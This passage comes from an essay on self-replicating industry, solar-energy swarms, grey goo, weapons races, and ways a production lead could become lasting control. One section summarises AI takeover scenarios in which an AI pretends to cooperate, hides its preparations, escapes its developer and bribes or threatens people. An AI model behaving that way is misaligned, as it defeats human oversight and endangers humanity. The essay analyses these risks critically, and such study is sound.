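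Refineries would also have to handle material whose composition changes as mining goes deeper. Mercury's core has more iron than its surface, so the first collectors might need a different design from later ones. On Earth, engineers adjust a smelter when its ore changes, but on Mercury AI would have to do it.

People on Earth would find it much harder to help robots on Mercury than on the Moon, because Mercury is much farther away. A radio signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, not the roughly ten minutes that Jim Cantrell, a former SpaceX executive, told Gerut a text would take. People could therefore direct lunar robots from Earth, though rather slowly. A signal to Mercury takes about 4 to 12 minutes each way, so a robot that dropped a part there would wait up to 25 minutes for instructions.

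Machines would also have to survive long enough to reproduce. Lunar dust is sharp and electrically charged, and temperatures range from about −185 °C to above 100 °C. A factory that makes its own mass in machinery each year would use a tenth of its output to replace worn-out machines if they lasted ten years, and would never grow if they lasted only one. A design flaw that takes five years to appear could by then have been copied into every machine.

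The finished swarm would also need maintenance. Project Dyson (2026), a website for planning such a swarm, quotes a study by Lacki, who expects most unmaintained swarms to destroy themselves through collisions within a few million years. A few million years is ample time for any human purpose, but a swarm that could no longer steer could become dangerous much sooner.

### The energy at stake

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. People use roughly 20 TW, or 2 × 10¹³ watts, counting all fuels and electricity. The ratio is

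3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³ ≈ 19 trillion

In one second, the Sun gives off as much energy as people would use in 600,000 years at the present rate. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is only about 9,000 times current use. An economy that used much of it would overheat the planet or leave little for anything else, so growth far beyond that level has to happen in space.

A complete swarm with one-third efficient collectors would supply about 6 trillion times current human energy use, but a partial swarm would be enough to put its owner far ahead of everyone on Earth. Even the slow version of the Mercury plan, with all the refining on the ground and the surface at 1,000 K, would launch enough material each year to build collectors producing 30 million times current use.

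Catching even a small fraction of the Sun's light would give an enormous lead. Collectors that caught a billionth of it would supply about 6,000 times as much energy as people use now. At Armstrong and Sandberg's 3.9 kg per square metre, they would weigh about 165 billion tonnes. A million tonnes of industry would reach that mass in between 17 and 18 doublings, instead of the 47 needed to catch all of the Sun's light.

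## Accidents, weapons and AI takeover

Self-copying machines could do enormous harm long before anyone captured a billionth of the Sun's light. They might escape and spread, supply a war effort, or help someone attack the Earth from space. An AI system might also use them against humanity. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses runaway nanomachines may still have good reason to fear an arms race.

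### Runaway replicators

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that artificial "plants" might crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He wrote that we "cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". This scenario became known as "grey goo".

Such a machine would have to do far more than a nanofactory. It would have to find its own food outdoors, digest many kinds of living matter, make every one of its own parts, and survive water, oxygen and sunlight. It would also have to spread faster than people could destroy it.

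Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly self-replicating nanomachines could consume the biosphere. They would need living matter for fuel as well as for carbon, because ordinary rock contains too little usable energy. If copying speed were the only limit, they could in theory finish in about three hours, but in practice they would also have to get rid of their heat.

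Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules, which is Drexler's estimate for processes that nobody has designed to save energy. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, so converting them would release 5 × 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months, that is about 10¹⁶ watts, or 500 times as much power as people use now. The Earth would have to radiate this heat on top of what it receives from the Sun. Since radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, a small addition warms the surface by

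ΔT ≈ T/4 × (heat from machines / heat from sunlight)

The machines' heat would add nearly 6% to the 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts that Earth receives as sunlight. Starting from 281 K, the temperature in Freitas's simplified model, the Earth would warm by about 4 °C. Faster machines would cause more warming and so be easier to notice. Most of the heat would come in the final doubling, and the table shows the shortest time Freitas calculated for that doubling.

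| Heat released per kg of machinery | If the Earth warms by 4 °C | If it warms by 19 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million joules | 19 months | 4 months |
| 10 million joules | 2 months | 12 days |
| 1 million joules | 6 days | 28 hours |
| 100,000 joules | 14 hours | 3 hours |

The reassuring result therefore depends on the machines' chemistry being inefficient. Freitas knew of no design efficient enough for the bottom row. Even after billions of years of evolution, plants and other living things use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they take up, so the top two rows are more plausible for early machines. Machines slow enough to stay cool would still have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimated would require destroying between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year.

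McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, an email to a discussion list, pointed out that a machine can kill something without converting all of it. If it turned a tenth of its food into copies and merely cut up the rest, it could spread about ten times as fast while producing the same heat, reducing the 20 months to two. He also objected that early detection does not guarantee containment, since people have detected AIDS, wildfires and invasions without always being able to stop them.

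Some of Freitas's own figures support McCluskey. In one scenario, airborne machines multiply on solar power until they block the sunlight, and instruments that could detect a 1% dimming would give only about three and a half hours' warning. Freitas expected dust monitors to give earlier warning, and thought defenders could catch up afterwards because machines that shade one another can no longer multiply exponentially. More generally, he argued that defenders could build their equipment in advance, would not have to spend effort on copying it, and could destroy a machine more easily than an attacker could make one. But once the attacking machines stopped multiplying and started destroying things, only the advantage of building in advance would still fully apply.

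That preparation would be a huge undertaking. Freitas estimates that inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take some 10²¹ microscopic robots. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in April 2000 that a nanotechnological shield might itself attack the biosphere, much as an overactive immune system attacks the body. Freitas and Merkle maintain that defences are feasible with significant effort. They also argue that trying to block research would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and mostly slow down responsible groups.

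The arguments that an accident is unlikely are stronger than the arguments for a shield. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. People could use a nanofactory to build a second one even if it were fixed in place, depended on prepared chemicals and had no ability to evolve. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition. Freitas also thought that a machine able to eat the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to build and was highly unlikely to arise purely by accident.

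All three men wanted the technology to go ahead, so they had a reason to calm public fears. Even so, the engineering argument is good, because the abilities that would make a replicator dangerous outdoors are useless in a factory and expensive to add. It doesn't rule out someone building one on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that this might be possible, but thought it would be very difficult and that there would be little incentive to try. They thought weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding.

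### Cheap weapons and arms races

An arms race of this kind requires only factories that can make weapons as easily as other goods and multiply faster than rivals can respond. Nanofactories might do this within weeks. More ordinary automated factories would probably take years, but they could start sooner.

Small autonomous weapons are an obvious product of self-replicating industry. The war in Ukraine has already led factories to make small drones by the million, but most still need a human pilot. Drones that pick their own targets would let a few people carry out a large attack. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned since 2017 that this could turn small weapons into weapons of mass destruction.

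Machinery that doubled every week would grow from 1 kg to about 1,000 tonnes in 20 weeks. It could then make a million 1 kg drones a week instead of more machinery. Shrinking a drone to a tenth of its length leaves room for about a thousandth of the battery, so very small drones can't travel far or fly against much wind. Someone would have to bring them close to their targets, and nets or closed doors would stop many of them.

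Mark Gubrud's 1997 conference draft, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, focused on how new weapons would affect relations between states more than on ingenious weapon designs. He thought a germ that killed people of a particular ancestry would endanger its creators and be useless against an enemy whose war machine didn't depend on people. He worried about a confrontation between roughly equal powers. Each would know that the other could enlarge its arsenal enormously at little cost, so neither would want to be the second to start building.

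A four-week head start would give one side 16 times as many weapons as an otherwise equal rival if both doubled their stocks every week, but only about 5% more if they doubled every year. Rapid doubling would also make inspections much less useful, because an arsenal that doubled every week would grow about 8,000-fold between visits three months apart.

Gubrud expected that large forces would then be stationed close together at sea and in space, and that whoever struck first would have an advantage. Suppose each side has 1,000 weapons, and 500 of them, used by surprise, can destroy 900 of the enemy's. The attacker is left with 500 against 100. If the same 500 weapons could destroy only 300, the attacker would be left with 500 against 700, and waiting would be safer. Countries now keep some of their nuclear missiles on submarines so that no surprise attack can destroy them all, but Gubrud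 feared that new weapons might find or disable even nuclear forces.

He also thought nuclear weapons would deter attacks until nanotechnology was highly refined, and that elected leaders would be reluctant to attack even a country that had lost its nuclear arsenal. He therefore doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead, and expected several to acquire the technology at about the same time. This makes conquest by one country less likely but the confrontation between equals more likely. Gubrud also expected tension in the same period from reduced trade, as production became local, and from competition for newly usable resources in the oceans, Antarctica and space.

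Umbrello and Baum think such fears may be overstated. They note that only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two ran an open-ended arms race. Countries have not raced in the same way to build biological or chemical weapons, and most military upgrades do not lead to war. Most states now prefer precise weapons to very destructive ones. If nanotechnology made precise weapons cheap, the United States and Russia might feel able to give up their nuclear weapons. That would remove the risk of a nuclear winter that could starve much of the world.

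This benefit could be very large, but the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Nuclear weapons have remained rare partly because uranium enrichment and plutonium production are difficult, and a machine that could make almost anything from common materials would remove many such obstacles to making other weapons. The Cold War arms race also took decades, which gave leaders time to learn from crises and negotiate. Leaders are also more willing to use precise weapons, as Umbrello and Baum acknowledge.

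Umbrello and Baum worry more about terrorists and rogue states than about arms races, because small groups could build powerful arsenals and hide them easily. Deterrence works badly against a group with no territory to retaliate against. But better sensors could expose hidden arsenals, and faster vaccine development could limit biological attacks. Umbrello and Baum tentatively expect the military effects to be good on balance, partly because few groups want to destroy the world. Their argument is most convincing if the defences come first, because a sensor network that takes years to install is little help against an arsenal that someone can build in weeks.

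### Attacks from space

Any machine that can move a large mass through space could also send it towards the Earth. In *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (*Nature*, 1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that a country able to push a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push a harmless one towards it. They doubted that any guarantee against misuse would be adequate given the danger.

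A rocky asteroid 1 km across, arriving at 20 km/s, would release as much energy as about 60,000 megatons of TNT, more than ten times the combined yield of the world's nuclear weapons. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a natural impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. If deflection technology raised the chance of a deliberate impact by more than that, it would increase the overall risk of such an impact.

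Deliberate impacts would be hard to arrange, however. An attacker would have to find a suitable asteroid and steer it precisely, probably for years, whereas a defender only has to make one miss. Other countries would have a long time to notice an attack and respond. When NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid about 160 metres across in 2022, astronomers easily measured the effect, even though the asteroid's speed changed by less than 3 millimetres a second. A state able to attempt such an attack would also have easier options, such as nuclear missiles, which can reach a chosen city in about half an hour. A large asteroid would harm the attacker too. The dilemma is therefore more serious for a future in which companies move asteroids routinely than for today's planetary defence.

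Objects dropped from orbit would be less destructive than many people imagine. An object moving at the orbital speed of 7.8 km/s carries about seven times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and would lose some of it in the atmosphere. Matching the energy of a 100-kiloton nuclear warhead would take nearly 14,000 tonnes of material, or almost 140 Starship loads. An orbital weapon might be useful for hitting a bunker quickly, but it would be an extremely expensive way to destroy a city.

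A launcher on the Moon would make the material much cheaper. A launcher big enough to supply a terawatt of satellites a year would throw about 14 million tons into space annually. If it threw solid metal at the Earth instead, a year's output would carry the energy of about 200 megatons of TNT, well below the combined yield of the world's nuclear arsenals. The projectiles would take days to arrive, and the launcher would be a large, fixed target.

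Cheap launches may affect nuclear deterrence sooner. The US Golden Dome programme, announced in 2025, includes plans for missile interceptors in orbit. A shield that could stop every missile in a full attack would be extremely hard to build, but a partial shield might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise attack, which could make striking first more tempting. Rivals would have a reason to build more missiles or to attack the orbiting interceptors.

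Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that histories of space travel usually leave out its most important product, the long-range ballistic missile, which passes through space and leaves very little warning of nuclear attack. If missiles count as space technology, then space technology has already made humanity less safe. He expects large-scale settlement to increase the danger. Colonies would become rival powers with few shared interests, and people living in different conditions might eventually become different species. The Earth would be exposed to attack from above, and governments that controlled their citizens' air and water could become extremely oppressive. He favours using space to monitor the Earth, support arms control and do science, but would put off colonisation.

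Space advocates reply that keeping everyone on one planet is also dangerous. Elon Musk wants a self-sufficient city on Mars partly as insurance against a disaster on Earth. In 2019, the astronomer Milan Ćirković answered a similar argument by the philosopher Phil Torres, calling the picture of inevitable conflict in space largely flawed. He feared that people who took it too seriously might delay or prevent a flourishing human future there.

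Both arguments depend on how much of what it needs a colony can make for itself. A settlement that imports its chips and medicines would be poor insurance because it would die soon after the Earth did, but it would also be too dependent on Earth to risk a war with it. A fully self-sufficient colony would be much better insurance and much better able to arm itself. Nobody is close to building one, so Deudney's warning is mainly about how to govern later expansion and gives little reason to oppose a research base or a few data centres in orbit.

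### Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligent AI that gets unwitting people to make the first crude molecular machines. Those machines build much tougher ones, which multiply in the open air, spread around the world and enter people's bodies. Everyone then dies at the same moment, before anyone knows there is a conflict.

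Freitas's heat limit would give little protection here, because killing people takes far less material than converting the biosphere. But the scenario also requires the AI to have a goal that people would try to block, be far better than people at science and planning, and hide its work until it is ready. The machines must be physically possible, and the AI must develop them with few experiments, which is much disputed.

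Nick Bostrom described a slower version in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI improves itself, then pretends to cooperate while it prepares in secret. When it no longer needs to hide, it might attack people with tiny weapons made by nanofactories it has spread around the world. Or it might ignore people and build, in which case it could cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and factories within days or weeks, and people would die because they had nowhere left to live. Bostrom told readers not to dwell on the details, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan.

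Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely much less on nanotechnology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central story follows an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and influences people. It releases an engineered disease that makes humanity more dependent on AI, and gradually gains the robots and industry it needs to do without people. Molecular machines far more advanced than those in living cells appear only late in the story. They present the story as one possible course of events, not a forecast. They still believe such machines are possible, and cite living cells as evidence.

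### Whether the argument needs nanotechnology

Yudkowsky calls his nanotechnology scenario a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. Refuting the scenario would therefore not show that humanity is safe. The argument has some merit, since a chess player can be sure of losing to a top computer program without knowing which moves it will make.

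But a scenario has to be achievable to set a lower bound on what an AI could do, even though it doesn't have to show the most an AI could do. If the nanomachines are impossible or would take 50 years to develop, the scenario sets no lower bound on what an AI could do soon. Yudkowsky would then need another route that works, or a general reason to think that one exists.

The chess comparison is a general reason of this kind, but chess players start with equal pieces. Even the best program will lose if it starts with too few. An AI that had to start with no factories, robots or legal rights would have a heavy handicap, which would shrink as people handed more over to it.

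An AI that wanted to replace humanity would have to defeat people and keep its own power stations, chip plants and repair crews running without them. Nanotechnology makes this scenario so frightening because it would do both quickly. Other methods tend to do only one. A pandemic or a war might kill most people, but an AI that depended on human workers would soon lose its electricity. A large robot workforce would replace those workers, but building one would take years even in Binder's model.

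People might not get a warning during those years, because companies and governments would be building the robots for their profitability, and the AI could wait until people had given it enough control. It could also bribe, deceive or threaten people into working for it, as human dictators do. So an AI could take over without nanotechnology, but an AI with almost no physical resources would probably need it, or something equally powerful, to take over suddenly. Without such technology, people would have more time to notice that AI was taking over essential work, and more opportunities to limit its control.

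An AI might take power by any of several routes, so doubts about one of them do less to reduce the overall danger. If it had five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, ruling out one of them, such as nanotechnology, would lower its overall chance only from 41% to 34%. But every route requires an AI that is both hostile and extremely capable, and without one they would all fail.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier AI systems would either have killed people by more ordinary means or have greatly advanced human research. He still considered an AI takeover a serious danger, but he expected it to involve many AI systems and a world already changing fast.

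### Pivotal acts

Some people have proposed using the same technology to prevent a takeover. Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that would greatly improve humanity's chances, usually by stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI. In his standard example, an aligned AI (one that reliably does what its developers intend) builds nanomachines to melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which most large AI systems run. He has said that this example illustrates the kind of power required and is not the plan he would recommend.

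The proposal addresses the problem that a developer who makes its own AI safe does not protect anyone from a careless competitor. If ten projects each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 65%, however safe an eleventh project was. Yudkowsky thought that something had to stop the other projects, and that it would be easier to align an AI for one limited task than to give it a complete and correct set of human values.

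But an AI that could design nanomachines to operate worldwide without killing anyone would already have most of the abilities that make a takeover possible. If its developers were wrong about whether it was aligned, the pivotal act could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and they could not safely test the act at full scale. Destroying the chips would also damage hospitals, laboratories and other services that depended on them. Manufacturers could make new chips, so the nanomachines would have to keep running to detect them, and someone would have to decide when to turn the machines off.

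Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A company that intends to impose its will on the world gives every government and competitor a reason to distrust it, race against it or sabotage it. The plan can also make the company's own staff more secretive and more willing to excuse the use of force. Critch preferred to aim for a good outcome that many institutions would bring about together.

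Christiano, too, thought the idea was misguided. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as improving alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit. This is a better plan if AI improves gradually and several developers have systems of similar strength. It is much weaker if one system jumps far ahead, because the smaller measures would have little time to work.

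By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were calling for governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence. Governments would have to enforce a halt too, but they could do it with inspectors, export controls and perhaps ordinary weapons, without first trusting an AI to build nanomachines.

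## How a production lead could become lasting control

A country whose factories multiplied faster than anyone else's might come to dominate the others without attacking them. Its rivals would keep their territory and might get richer, but their share of the world economy would shrink each year. If their share fell far enough, the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage. For that to happen, its economy would have to keep growing faster than theirs, and they would have to fail to copy or stop that growth.

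### Growth that favours the biggest

Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. Davidson expects AGI and robots to change this pattern, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers as well as more machines. The extra workers would produce more output and better technology, which would be used to make still more workers, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

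He illustrates the idea with a formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting output and t is time in years. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.001 and two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40. At first, the larger economy grows at 6% a year and the smaller one at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
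|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months after the last row, the leader's output would become infinite, so the formula must break down before then. How large a share the leader reaches depends on how fast its output can grow before that happens. To reach a 90% share, its output has to grow 16 times as fast as it did at the start. If it began by doubling every 30 years, it would then be doubling about every two years, and at a 99% share, every eight weeks. Davidson thinks this is possible because he expects that AI labour and physical equipment could eventually double within weeks.

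The formula assumes that the two countries do not trade, that they never copy each other's technology, and that growth accelerates. In the simplest models of full automation, growth is fast but steady, so a leader with a 60% share would keep that share but not increase it.

### Trade and missing parts

Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, its share would drop below 5% in 12 years under the formula. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own.

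He thinks a leader in AI could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is already 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, and the comparison makes sense only if it applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

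Even a bloc that produced most of the world's output would not be self-sufficient. The most advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on factories run by TSMC in Taiwan. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. Because all countries would shrink by the same proportion, the leader would keep its majority while it rebuilt. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings of output, which is 48 years at the recent pace, 19 months at one doubling a year, and 11 days at one a week. A fast-growing leader could therefore credibly threaten to stop trading. It might use the threat to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead, or withdraw from trade gradually so that its output never fell.

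This assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell to a fifth and everyone else's to a half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become a deficit of 12 to 20. The leader would also have to learn to make what it was missing before it could return to rapid growth, and an economy that has run out of chips cannot double every week. Davidson's reply is therefore convincing for a bloc that contains most of the chip industry, but much less so for the United States alone.

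The allies in such a bloc might also worry that some members would later leave the others behind. If 51 of 100 equal economies could combine to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson answers that a bloc might take the risk anyway, share an ideology that holds it together, or use AI to let its members make promises they could not break. A single country has less to fear because its government can stop regions from splitting off. But in a bloc that had only just passed 50% of world output, the United States would start with nearly half of the bloc's output, so its allies would have good reason to ask for guarantees.

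### Copying

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that rivals could copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades, partly because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. AI companies also reveal a lot about their work. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improved when given more computing time to reason, the graph the company published made similar systems much easier to build. A government also can't stop foreigners from buying a robot and taking it apart to copy it.

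Trade would also spread the new industry. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build better robots with German machines, and those robots would build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the profit. To prevent this spread, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making very profitable sales, and they might lose the business to China.

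Davidson therefore thinks that outgrowing the world would take a large, well-coordinated effort. In the version he considers most likely, the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries. If China led in AI, a Chinese bloc might do the same to the United States and its allies.

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks copying the leader's technology might be too slow to matter. If the leader's economy and research ran at 100 times the normal speed, human engineers who took a year to copy one of its robots would end up with a design that was, in effect, a century old. He also expects fewer leaks, because a human spy can't join a research team made up of AI systems. Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since the copiers would have AI too and would start with more clues. Kokotajlo, however, had assumed that the rivals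 had no comparable AI. Davidson accepted that in that case a six-month lag might be too long for the rivals to make up, unless they could use the leader's AI.

They still disagree about timing. Davidson expects AI software progress to slow at some point, which would let the rivals catch up in AI before most of the new industry is built. Kokotajlo expects the leader to own most of the useful factories by then. He argued that even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

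A country with 5% of the world's industrial capital would have to multiply it by 19 to match what everyone else has now. Doing so in six months would mean doubling it about every six weeks. At one doubling a year, which is roughly what estimates for automated factories suggest, its capital would grow by only 41% in that time. Kokotajlo's argument is sound if something like nanotechnology arrives almost as soon as superintelligence does. With more ordinary factories, rivals would have years to copy them.

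### Leads that feed on themselves

A lead can become permanent even if the follower keeps copying the leader. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a contest between two blocs in which copying constantly narrows the gap while other forces widen it. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself so strongly that no policy the follower adopts can restore the balance.

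The model tracks how far apart the blocs are in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. If both have plenty of hardware, two equations describe the core of it once the initial head start has faded:

yearly change in quality gap = −a × (quality gap) + β × (use gap)

yearly change in use gap = ρ × (quality gap) − b × (use gap)

The model measures gaps on a logarithmic scale. In it, a and b are the rates at which copying and catching up would close each gap on its own. β represents learning from use, since a bloc that uses AI more widely gains more experience to improve it. ρ represents the tendency of better AI to spread further through the economy. When a and b are positive, the lead grows if βρ is greater than ab. For example, suppose a and b are both 0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.1, equal gaps shrink by 10% a year. If both are 0.3, equal gaps grow by 10% a year,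 even though the follower copies just as fast.

A similar loop involves hardware. A richer bloc can buy more chips and data centres, which let it use more AI and become richer still. Neither loop requires an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma models as a quality gap that grows by itself.

He ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years, and followed each contest for 20 years. In about half of them, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. A tenth of that leader's income, spent on hardware, would be at least ten times the follower's entire income. The blocs were converging in about a fifth of the runs, and the length of the head start hardly changed that share. It mostly affected how large the gaps became in the runs where they were growing.

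These proportions are not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as a forecast. They depend heavily on the range he chose for the quality gap's own growth rate, from −0.3 to 0.5. He treated every value in that range as equally likely, so 62.5% of runs have an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. About 78% of runs with an explosion reached that gap, compared with only about 5% of those without one. Someone who accepted all his other ranges but gave an intelligence explosion a 10% chance should expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time.

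Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, then tried to hold the leader back. The table shows how often a medium-strength response prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have developed within the 20 years.

| Follower's response | No intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and new infrastructure | 67.5% | 6.2% |
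| Restrict the leader's access to foreign markets | 14.5% | 0.6% |

The first column is based on only about 80 runs and on the assumption that a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income can still cut off the leader's chip supply. That would be realistic only if the bloc controlled something like ASML. Acting earlier worked better, especially against an intelligence explosion.

Compared with Davidson, Sytsma accounts more fully for copying but says less about missing parts, because each bloc in his model makes a single generic product. He also assumes that AI can replace all human labour. He stresses that economic dominance is not the same as the power to coerce others.

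In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Economies have recently taken about 30 years to double. But the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's, or three doublings larger, and Britain is not 90 years behind. A larger economy implies this kind of lead only if its extra size comes from technology that the rival doesn't have. Even without better technology, though, a country with more factories can make more weapons.

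### A single company

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for favourable laws, or by sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's most capable thinking, but hardly any of the world's factories.

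The world has roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company started with $1 trillion, it would pass that total on its ninth doubling, when it would have $512 trillion. If its monopoly lasted only nine more months, its capital would have to double every month. At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years.

This calculation leaves out growth in the rest of the world. If everyone else's capital also doubled every year, a company that doubled its capital every six months would take almost nine years to overtake them, and one that doubled it yearly would never catch up. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after AGI. He later added that he should have considered the much stronger AI that might exist at the end of an intelligence explosion, which made monthly doubling more plausible to him.

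A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help a competitor. But it has no territory or army, and the government that controls the land under its factories could tax them, break up the company or seize everything. That government would have strong national security reasons to do so, since the company's machinery could also make weapons. A company would therefore probably need a government's support, or enough influence over one to stop it from acting.

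### Power without workers

A group that seized a government could remove several of these obstacles at once. Davidson thinks such a group might try to dominate the world and would have few scruples about making its own citizens poorer to do so. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group could block every sale that would help rivals copy its technology. He doubts the United States would otherwise achieve this coordination.

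Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In March 1920, soldiers and politicians who had seized power in Berlin gave up after four days because workers went on strike and civil servants would not cooperate. A government with AI administrators and robot workers could ignore a strike, or could use robot soldiers to suppress one. It would also depend less on taxes from people's wages, which give even harsh governments some reason to keep the population healthy and educated. An elected government could end up in this position without a coup if it automated its army and civil service and left the AI systems answerable to very few people.

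A group that took power while people still built and repaired the robots would need those people's cooperation for years. That need would disappear once robots could maintain themselves, so the danger of a lasting dictatorship grows as closure approaches 100%.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in industrial growth, and might win the industrial race after losing the race to AGI. Forced saving could give them that advantage. In Damon Binder's estimates, normal consumption lengthens the economy's doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2. After ten years, an economy that consumed nothing would be about 14 times as large as an otherwise equal one that consumed a normal share. No government could cut consumption to nothing, but one that didn't face elections could cut it further than one that did. In an interview with Moorhouse, Binder argued that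 competition makes it hard for any country to keep choosing slow growth, so democracies might come under pressure to cut consumption as well.

### Turning a lead into a permanent share

A technological lead on Earth might not last, because the leader's growth would slow once it had discovered nearly everything worth discovering, and others would catch up. Davidson's second argument is that claiming resources in space could prevent this. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country that temporarily had 90% of world output used it to claim 90% of the Sun's energy, it would keep that share even after its rivals had matched its technology.

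In this version, space preserves a lead that already exists. It could create one only if a country with 60% of world output could take, say, 95% of the resources in space. Davidson leaves open whether the country could do this. Its rivals would see what was at stake and race for their own share. But it might get there first and keep them out, or promise not to interfere with them on Earth if they let it go ahead.

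Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, thinks someone could gain control of humanity's future at any of three stages. The first is a contest for the Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins it, the contest moves to the Sun's energy and then to the rest of the galaxy. He guesses the first stage will settle about 70% of the long-term outcome and the second about 30%. He thinks the third hardly matters, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving the solar system.

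In Stone's model of the second stage, a small set of solar collectors powers asteroid mining, which supplies material for more collectors. After four years, the set is about 80 times its original size. If the first country or company had invested $500 million, a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to match it, or about $75 billion if it started a year later. Large governments could afford either sum, but Stone doubts they could build and launch so much equipment in time. The latecomer could also lose sunlight it already had, because a competitor can put collectors closer to the Sun and shade those farther out.

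Kokotajlo objected that such a head start was unlikely, because any country able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and would know that waiting even a year would be ruinous. Davidson suggested that Earth might have so much room for growth that the contest would be over before it reached space. There is some numerical support for this. Sunlight reaching Earth allows about 13 doublings of energy use, and the leader in the opening example needs fewer than seven to reach 98%. But that example assumes accelerating growth. If growth is fast but steady, nobody wins on Earth, and a head start in space matters much more.

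### Closing the route to space

A country that got into space first might try to stop others from following, for example by filling the orbits around the Earth with debris. In Forethought's rough research note *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse concluded that this probably wouldn't work.

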